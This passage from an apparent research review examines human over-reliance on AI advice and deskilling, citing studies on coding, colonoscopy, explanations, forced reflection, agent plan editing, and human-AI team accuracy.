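InfoQ (2026) describes the AI group's quiz score as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the score about a quarter lower in relative terms. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points, so the true loss could be small or very serious.

The two groups differed most on debugging questions. People without AI had to work through their own errors, which probably taught them what Trio's errors mean. People whose assistant supplied working code had less reason to learn this. Weaker debugging skills could also affect code review, since a programmer who can't see why code fails will struggle to check what an AI writes. If many junior programmers learn with AI this way, a company could have too few competent reviewers when it has more code to review.

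Scores varied widely with how participants used the AI. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. The researchers identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. People who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. People who had the AI write code and then asked questions until they understood it took about 24 minutes and scored 86%.

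On these figures, understanding the code took about five extra minutes. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. The groups were also small, with 26 people divided among six patterns, or about four in each. The slowest participants, who kept turning to the AI to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Relying on the AI may have kept them from learning, or they may have relied on it because they were already struggling.

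Researchers could test whether asking questions causes better learning by assigning some people an assistant that only explains and others one that only writes code. The quiz also came right after the task. A month later, the difference might be smaller if both groups had forgotten most of what they knew, or larger if they had kept working the same way.

Some participants asked the AI as many as 15 questions or spent more than 30% of the available time writing them, which helps explain why the AI group was not clearly faster. A newer coding agent that needs less prompting might save more time, but that would not by itself help its user understand the code.

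### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The students and programmers failed to learn something new, but experienced doctors might lose a skill they already have. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths in the bowel) less often after their centres had introduced it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors who use AI lose skill in this way, but it gives more detail on the Polish data. These cover 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The six-point fall in detection has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period. Because the periods were so short, a seasonal change could still account for some or all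 of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with software that marks possible growths, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The last row of the table uses the trial's figures for individual doctors.

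| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| The 4 inexperienced doctors who did at least 80 procedures in the last phase | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but Pedersen and colleagues' analysis, which allowed for differences between doctors, found no significant change from the first phase to the last. The group's average in the last phase still showed over half of the gain, but the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 56 procedures between them in that phase, which pushed the average up. The other four ended about where they had begun.

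The AI therefore helped these doctors while it was on but had little lasting effect, good or bad, much like the tutoring chatbot the Turkish students used. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to persist. It may have faded because a box around a polyp shows a doctor where to look without teaching her how to spot polyps herself.

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Both intervals include a modest loss, with odds between 0.76 and 0.89 times the original, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

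Neither study settles whether doctors lose skill after using AI. The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss, just as they could have made one appear in Poland. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it and would have had little to lose when it was switched off.

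## Explanations, forced reflection and better information as remedies

People follow wrong advice either because they don't check it or because they check it and miss the mistake. Researchers have tried to fix both problems, for example by having the AI explain its advice or by making people wait before they see the advice. A remedy that makes people check more won't necessarily make them better at finding mistakes, and it may lead them to reject good advice.

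### Explanations that made advice more convincing

An explanation should help a person notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong. Early studies seemed to support this, with people scoring higher when the AI explained itself. But the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using questions that people and the AI answered about equally well.

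Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer that the researchers wrote.

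Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

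On the book reviews, by contrast, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

The LSAT explanations were especially unlikely to expose a mistake. For each wrong answer, the researchers wrote a supporting argument in the same style as the arguments for right answers. A participant who was unsure of the answer then had to find the flaw in an argument written to sound reasonable.

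Explanations could also add little to the confidence score, because seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 verdicts with the lowest confidence. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this pattern by explaining only the AI's verdict when confidence was high, and both possible verdicts when it was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Since 18 of the 25 low-confidence verdicts were right, extra doubt could lead people to reject correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

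The survey asked participants how useful the AI was, not how much they trusted it. On the beer reviews, 70% called its help useful when they saw adaptive explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence score. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Participants therefore liked these explanations, even though they performed no better with them.

RoBERTa, the AI that judged the reviews, was an early language model that sorted texts into categories and could not hold a conversation. The experiments therefore did not test the effect of asking a chatbot to defend its answer or argue against it, as people can now. But more recent work, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), has also found limited benefits.

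### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They borrowed a remedy from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision. For example, a doctor might have to complete a checklist or pause before making a diagnosis. Like the instructions that made the Turkish students' chatbot a better tutor, a forcing function builds the safeguard into the help instead of relying on people to be careful.

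In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates.

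Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. Buçinca and colleagues tested forced reflection in three ways: participants had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced reflection |
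|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who never saw its advice. It also brought almost no overall gain. The percentages allow a rough estimate of how many correct choices people made on the 75 meals in every 100 where the AI was right:

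Immediate advice: 56 − (25 × 0.08) = 54

Forced reflection: 57 − (25 × 0.27) ≈ 50

With forced reflection, people made about five more correct choices when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right, so it made them more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Forced reflection could still be worthwhile when following wrong advice is much more harmful than ignoring right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings only weakly support this. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with forced reflection and 3.91 with immediate advice, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78, respectively. Neither difference was significant. Participants found forced reflection more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but the task about equally difficult (2.84 against 2.86).

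The evidence for this claim is mainly correlational. People who trusted or preferred the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This could reflect differences between people as well as between designs, since someone who readily trusts an AI may follow more bad advice however it is presented.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forced reflection mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole task right 11% of the time with forced reflection, up from 2% with immediate advice. The rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively, so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the measure.

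### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. This disputed the idea that people over-rely on AI unless something forces them to think. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

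They tested this with mazes in which participants had to find which of four exits was correct. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the route, without solving the maze themselves.

The first of the five experiments had 340 participants and used three sizes of maze. Without explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance only on the largest mazes, where it also improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the medium mazes too, so checking may need to become much easier before over-reliance falls.

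In other experiments, over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to follow. In a maze task, for example, a highlighted route is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which a person has to match to the maze. People also over-relied less when they could earn more for correct answers, which is hard to explain if over-reliance is a fixed bias.

The argument can be expressed as a simple rule. If checking always finds a mistake, it is worth doing when:

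Chance of error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose a missed error wastes 60 minutes and a check takes 5. Checking saves time overall when the chance of error is above 5/60, or one in twelve. If the AI is wrong once in 20 answers, checking 100 answers takes 500 minutes and saves only 300. If it is wrong once in five, the same checks save 1,200 minutes.

When a check finds only some mistakes, the saving is the possible saving multiplied by the share of mistakes it finds. The table shows how different changes would affect the threshold.

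| Situation | Minutes per check | Share of errors found | Minutes lost per missed error | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 100% | 60 | 1 error in 12 |
| An explanation makes checking quicker | 1 | 100% | 60 | 1 error in 60 |
| A persuasive explanation hides half the errors | 5 | 50% | 60 | 1 error in 6 |
| A missed error costs twice as much | 5 | 100% | 120 | 1 error in 24 |

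The highlighted routes resemble the second row because they made mistakes quick to find. The LSAT explanations were closer to the third row, since a plausible argument for a wrong answer can make checking less effective. This difference may be why explanations helped in one experiment and not in the other. Forced reflection makes people put some of the effort of checking into every answer, including those that are not worth checking.

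A person can apply the rule only if she knows roughly how often the AI is wrong, and someone who never checks may never find out. The person checking may also not be the one harmed by a mistake, as with Dell'Acqua's recruiters and their employers. Paying people for accuracy, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did, brings the interests of the two closer together.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep differences in trust from affecting the results. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, gave no feedback during the main task and called its answers "suggestions". Reliance and accuracy still improved on the largest mazes, which suggests that a remedy can work without changing trust. But real explanations seldom reveal mistakes as clearly as a path drawn through a maze wall.

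### Information about the situation

Making AI advice easier to check won't help a person who lacks the facts to recognise a mistake. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) gave people some of those facts before the AI offered its advice.

Participants recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. In each of ten scenarios, they studied six charts about a probe's planned landing and decided whether to go ahead. Then they saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision. Before looking at the charts, some participants also saw information about navigation satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere, and some of them had to answer questions about this information.

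In one study, 90 people decided whether to land or abort with recommendations from an AI that was always right, and another 90 used an AI that was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. With the second AI, people who had information about the surroundings followed significantly fewer wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). The share of wrong recommendations they followed fell towards 40%, while they tended to accept right recommendations more often. Because there were only two choices, anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation made the right decision.

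Everyone in this experiment, with or without the extra information, had to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice. The benefit therefore came on top of a form of forced reflection. But the information may not have been the only cause, because participants who received it also saw the AI's own judgment of whether conditions were risky, which was always correct. Some may have rejected the AI's later, wrong recommendation because of that earlier warning.

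Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the information also improved situation awareness, but they inferred this from how often participants' choices matched the AI's recommendation before they saw it. When the AI was always right, agreement rose from roughly 60–85% to 80–95% (p = 0.0001), so participants were at least making better judgments. With the less reliable AI, the change was not significant (p = 0.21), and agreement is also a poor sign of awareness because a person can agree with an AI that is wrong.

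According to the paper's abstract, the information accurately calibrated trust, but trust ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.48 with the less reliable AI). Each level of information had about 30 participants, so a modest change could have gone undetected. The clearest result is that people followed wrong advice less often and made better decisions in those cases, without a detectable change in trust. They also reported more mental demand and effort, so the remedy has a drawback even when time is not short.

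These participants were novices making simulated decisions, and the researchers had designed the AI's mistakes to be detectable. Professional operators may already know to check the weather. They may also have dozens of other readings to follow, and another screen could then distract them from the reading that matters.

### Editing and approving an agent's plan

Language-model agents can plan a task and then carry it out, which gives users more than one chance to catch a mistake. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether user involvement at each stage helps. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks, including setting an alarm, exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

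A faulty plan for exchanging currency put two transactions into one step, so the agent left one out and failed every time. Letting participants edit the plan raised the success rate to between 10% and 13%. Most participants still did not fix the fault, although they could see the plan and had tools for splitting a step.

But people also damaged good plans. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Three plans began with a perfect quality score of 5, and their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time without plan editing and 75% to 82% with it. Under the checking rule, the only drawback of checking correct work is the time it takes, but a person may also introduce a mistake.

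Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The agent often chose an itinerary that did not meet the user's requirements, even though its plan was correct. It succeeded in at most 6% of cases when it acted on its own and in 22% to 23% when participants could intervene. Across all six tasks, however, average success was 54% with no user involvement and 56% with user involvement at both stages.

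He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were good. The paper's figures imply that, among people who could not edit the plans, about 87% on average trusted the flawed ones and about the same share trusted the good ones.

Taking part in planning did not make people's trust more accurate. Calibrated trust in plans, measured as trusting a perfect plan or distrusting an imperfect one, averaged about 50% in every group. Overall trust ratings did not change significantly either. Participation increased mental demand and frustration, and although people intervened more, performance improved only on some tasks.

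The measure of calibrated trust is also flawed. Participants judged whether a plan would lead to a correct result, but He and colleagues scored their answers by the quality of the plan. The agent completed the credit-card task correctly 78% of the time when it worked automatically, so trusting its plan was often reasonable, but this counted as miscalibrated because the plan was imperfect. Trusting the Japan plan counted as well calibrated because the plan was perfect, even though it usually led to the wrong result.

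GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, but that would not necessarily make editing more useful. If nearly every plan is already good, users have fewer plans to fix and more that they could make worse. An agent could instead ask for approval at the steps where it is most likely to fail, if it can predict them.

### A classifier that asks for help

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this approach with a neural network that labels pictures of animals and vehicles. The network calculates a probability for each label, but the probability can be high even when the label is wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict whether the first network's chosen label was correct.

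For each picture, the screen showed whether the classifier needed help. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to enter a label themselves. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence score and rated their trust in it. Everyone labelled 50 pictures with the trained self-assessment and 50 with a version that used the ordinary probabilities. The classifier's own accuracy was 80% with both versions.

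| First round of eight people, average for 50 pictures | Ordinary probabilities | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.10 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

At 80% accuracy, the classifier would mislabel ten of the 50 pictures. People therefore stepped in on about 5.3 of its errors with the ordinary probabilities and 7.6 with the trained self-assessment. They caught more errors with the self-assessment even though they intervened less often overall, about 11.7 times compared with 14.6, including unnecessary takeovers. Forced reflection, by contrast, made people reject more wrong advice but also more right advice.

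Trust rose too, by about 34% in the first round. In a second round with eight more people, the system also used a prediction of each person's trust to decide when to ask for help, and trust was about 52% higher with the trained self-assessment. Appropriate reliance and performance improved along with trust in both rounds. The classifier was no more accurate, so people seem to have valued being able to tell when they didn't need to intervene.

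The evidence comes from only 16 people, all engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked. The participants had experience with AI and could easily recognise a horse or a ship. After every picture, they also saw how the classifier had done, which would be impossible in many jobs. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations.

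Even an AI's imperfect self-assessment can help people decide which of its verdicts to check. Suppose that, for the 50 reviews Bansal and colleagues used, each check takes 5 minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one, while a missed mistake wastes 60 minutes. Under the checking rule, a verdict is then worth checking if its chance of being wrong is above one in twelve. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 low-confidence verdicts (28%) and 1 of the 25 high-confidence verdicts (4%), so only the low-confidence verdicts are worth checking.

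Check nothing: 8 × 60 = 480 minutes

Check everything: 50 × 5 = 250 minutes

Check the 25 low-confidence verdicts: (25 × 5) + (1 × 60) = 185 minutes

The savings depend on confidence scores that match the AI's actual accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had to correct RoBERTa's unreliable scores before using them. High scores on wrong answers would direct people away from the answers they most need to check.

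A good self-assessment could also create a new kind of over-reliance. After weeks of accurate requests for help, a person might stop looking at pictures when the classifier displays "I Do Not Need Assistance", much as Skitka's students missed events when their aid gave no alert. Warmsley and colleagues' participants worked through only 50 pictures with each version, too few to show whether this would happen. A longer test could include occasional high-confidence errors by the classifier and measure whether people still catch them.

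## How often people with AI help beat the person or the AI alone

People working with the classifier that asked for help were much more accurate than the classifier alone, a result few human-AI teams match. Across published experiments, people usually perform better with AI help than without it, but on average the team does worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### A hundred experiments with both baselines

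*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments gave 370 comparisons in total.

They used Hedges' g to combine results from tests with different scoring. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

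| Person and AI together, compared with | Experiments | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two | Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

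On that 10-point scale, people gained 6.4 points from the AI's help but finished 2.3 points below the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gain may be overstated, because there were signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. Both figures are averages and do not measure how often teams beat the person or the AI alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and chance differences in who took part explain only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two.

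About 85% of the comparisons came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let a person supply the idea and leave routine details to the AI, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then picks one of the two answers. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

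Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference overall. Those averages combine explanations that expose the AI's mistakes with ones that hide them, and good confidence scores with bad ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every version of the AI was right 66% of the time, but the versions differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When confidence separated them better, people with AI help were more likely to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. A 0.1 improvement in separation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in accuracy relative to the better of those two baselines.

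### Why the stronger partner matters

Human-AI teams outperformed their better member by the most when that member was the person. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which an AI was 73% accurate. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its answer. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

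A simpler explanation is that people tend to keep their own answers. Suppose someone accepts half of the AI's useful corrections and resists 90% of its harmful ones in two sets of 100 questions. In the first set, only the AI is right on 30 questions and only the person is right on 10. In the second, these numbers are reversed.

AI stronger, team compared with AI: (10 × 0.9) − (30 × 0.5) = −6

Person stronger, team compared with person: (10 × 0.5) − (30 × 0.1) = +2

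The person handles advice equally well in both sets, but the team performs worse than the AI alone in the first and better than the person alone in the second. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to measure separately how people respond to useful corrections and to harmful ones.

People may also stop correcting an AI that is much better than they are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this the "dominance trap" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and report signs of it in seven clinical case studies. They show mathematically that outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone depends on whether either can identify and correct the other's errors.

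### Generative AI and outcome feedback

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers systems that classify or predict, because its search ended about seven months after ChatGPT appeared. The same researchers have since examined generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. Its October 2026 release contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

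People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, about 9% of the total, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments but remains statistically significant.

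Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, teams also improved more over the person alone when the AI gave explanations. But as in the early studies of explanations, people may simply have followed a better AI more often. The researchers did not correct for testing many such factors, and they describe these results as exploratory.

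The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about which papers to include, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes from 30 papers. These checks are too small to show how many suitable papers the agents missed.

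A narrower meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a smaller benefit. Across 21 comparisons, people produced more creative ideas with generative AI than without it (g = 0.27, interval 0.02 to 0.53). For creative writing, the average effect was close to zero (0.05, interval −0.41 to 0.51), so AI help on an open-ended task does not guarantee a gain even over the person alone.

Most of these experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 questions and no practice, and only 10 papers included feedback on whether people's answers were right.

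The effect of feedback depended on whether the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, they did somewhat better on average (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback may show people which explanations come with right answers. But only 24 comparisons had both, and no study assigned feedback at random, so other features of those studies could account for the difference. Prompt feedback is also unavailable in many jobs. A doctor, for example, may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right, if at all.

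Training people directly about an AI's strengths has had mixed results. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), it raised accuracy by 5.2% at spotting traffic lights in noisy pictures but had no effect on multiple-choice questions.

### Matching faces with an algorithm's help

Passport officers judge whether a photograph shows the person in front of them, increasingly with help from facial recognition. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) gave 160 people a similar task. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 other pairs with a simulated system's answer on the screen. The researchers told them the system was 95% accurate, and it was wrong on 2 of the 40 pairs.

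People averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system's help, so most benefited, but they would have done better still by copying every answer. The paper's averages show where they lost ground on the 40 assisted pairs:

Errors by the system: 2.0

Errors that people corrected: −1.1

Right answers that people overturned: +2.6

Errors in the final decisions: 3.5

The larger problem was therefore that people rejected good advice. But they also over-relied on the system when it was wrong. They had judged about 78% of these difficult pairs correctly when working alone, but only about 56% when they saw the system's wrong answer. If they had matched their solo accuracy on those pairs and accepted the system's answer on all the others, they would have averaged about 99% correct.

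Before using the system, 130 people said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. Those who trusted it improved more, by a median of 10 percentage points against 6.25. However, they corrected fewer of its two errors (an average of 1.06 against 1.33), though this exploratory result only just reached significance. Because the system was right on 38 of 40 pairs, greater willingness to follow it improved results overall, but neither group's average accuracy reached the system's 95%.

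In this experiment, 37 of the 160 people scored above the system's 95%, another 37 matched it, and 86 scored lower. Fifteen made no mistakes. If everyone had been equally likely to correct a system error, and equally likely to overturn a right answer, only about three people would have made no mistakes, so some people probably used the system better than others. Those who used it better tended to be good at matching faces already, but the system made only two errors per person, which is too few to identify these people reliably.

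Participants also expected to do badly. They knew the system's accuracy, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 expected to beat it. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would overturn the system's right answers, without being able to say why.

The participants were novices, and the researchers had added errors that the real algorithm did not make. With a more accurate system, people would have fewer errors to correct and just as many chances to overturn a right answer. Two of the researchers had found in earlier work that people and the algorithm tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, which limits how much either can correct the other.

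### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and an AI is a weaker reason for confidence if both relied on the same evidence. Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

Suppose the driver and her navigation assistant are choosing between a bridge (answer A) and a tunnel (answer B). Both have the same traffic bulletin, which favours the bridge by 1.0 unit of evidence. The driver also remembers roadworks near the bridge, which favours the tunnel by 0.8. The assistant has separate data on slow traffic near the bridge, which favours the tunnel by 0.6.

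Driver alone: 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the bridge

Assistant alone: 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the bridge

Adding their views: 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for the bridge

Counting the bulletin once: 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4, or 0.4 for the tunnel

If these units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the driver starts out 55% sure of the bridge and becomes 65% sure after the assistant agrees. But their combined evidence makes the tunnel 60% likely to be the better choice, so the agreement has raised her confidence in the less supported answer. Reliance rates based on disagreements leave out such cases.

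Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model in which a person and an AI each have some cues about a question with two equally likely answers. The AI gives the person the total strength of its evidence, and she combines that with her own.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | τ_H for the person, τ_A for the AI | How informative each one's evidence is |
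| Overlap | λ | Share of the AI's cues that the person already has |
| Awareness | α | How fully she allows for the overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 |
| Trust | β | Weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount |

The model assumes that cues are normally distributed and independent given the right answer. It also assumes that the person knows how capable she and the AI are and adds up the evidence using fixed weights. If she fully accounts for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's, and does not discount the AI, the team is at least as accurate as either partner alone. Any loss must therefore come from how she combines the evidence.

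The driver's case is simpler than the model in one respect, because the person in the model sees only the two totals. If the driver knew that half of the assistant's evidence overlapped with hers, but not which half, the model's best rule would reduce the combined 0.6 to 0.4. She would be less sure of the bridge but would still choose it. She would reach the right answer only if she knew that the assistant had used the bulletin, so an assistant that names its sources could help more than one that gives only a verdict.

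For a person who ignores the overlap completely (α = 0), the model gives:

Team accuracy = Φ((τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)))

Φ converts the ratio of signal to noise into the chance of a right answer. Overlap appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always lowers the team's accuracy for a given AI. The table applies the formula to a person who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone and who gives the AI's evidence full weight (β = 1).

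| AI's capability (person = 1) | AI alone | Team, 30% overlap | Team, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 64.7% | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| 0.80 | 73.6% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 1.00 | 76.0% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| 1.10 | 77.1% | 81.4% | 76.9% |

With 90% overlap, the team's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the AI's capability rises from almost nothing to 0.29, because the new information the AI adds does not make up for the extra double-counting. Accuracy then rises with capability, and the team beats the person alone once capability exceeds 0.80. Above about 1.07, the AI alone beats the team, even though the team is still improving. With 30% overlap, the team's accuracy rises with the AI's capability throughout the table.

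In general, AI help can make this person worse than she is alone only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, which is half of the AI's cues at full trust and three quarters at half trust. Trusting the AI less can therefore protect someone who double-counts evidence, but it also wastes a good AI's advice, so the AI alone outperforms the team sooner. Even at full trust and 90% overlap, the harm from a weak AI is less than one percentage point in the table, much smaller than the possible loss from ignoring a strong AI.

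Kong and colleagues compared the model with data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% before seeing the response to 82.4% after. People using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% it scored alone. People using the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% it scored alone.

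These data could not test the model's prediction of harm from weak AI. People gave the AI's evidence about 28% of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. People did not ignore the overlap completely, but the data could not show how well they allowed for it. The main loss came from people trusting GPT-4o too little.

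A simulated rule chose between a person's answer and GPT-4o's based on the person's confidence and the AI's record on each question. It would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and it would have followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than people did. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read Llama's response and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.
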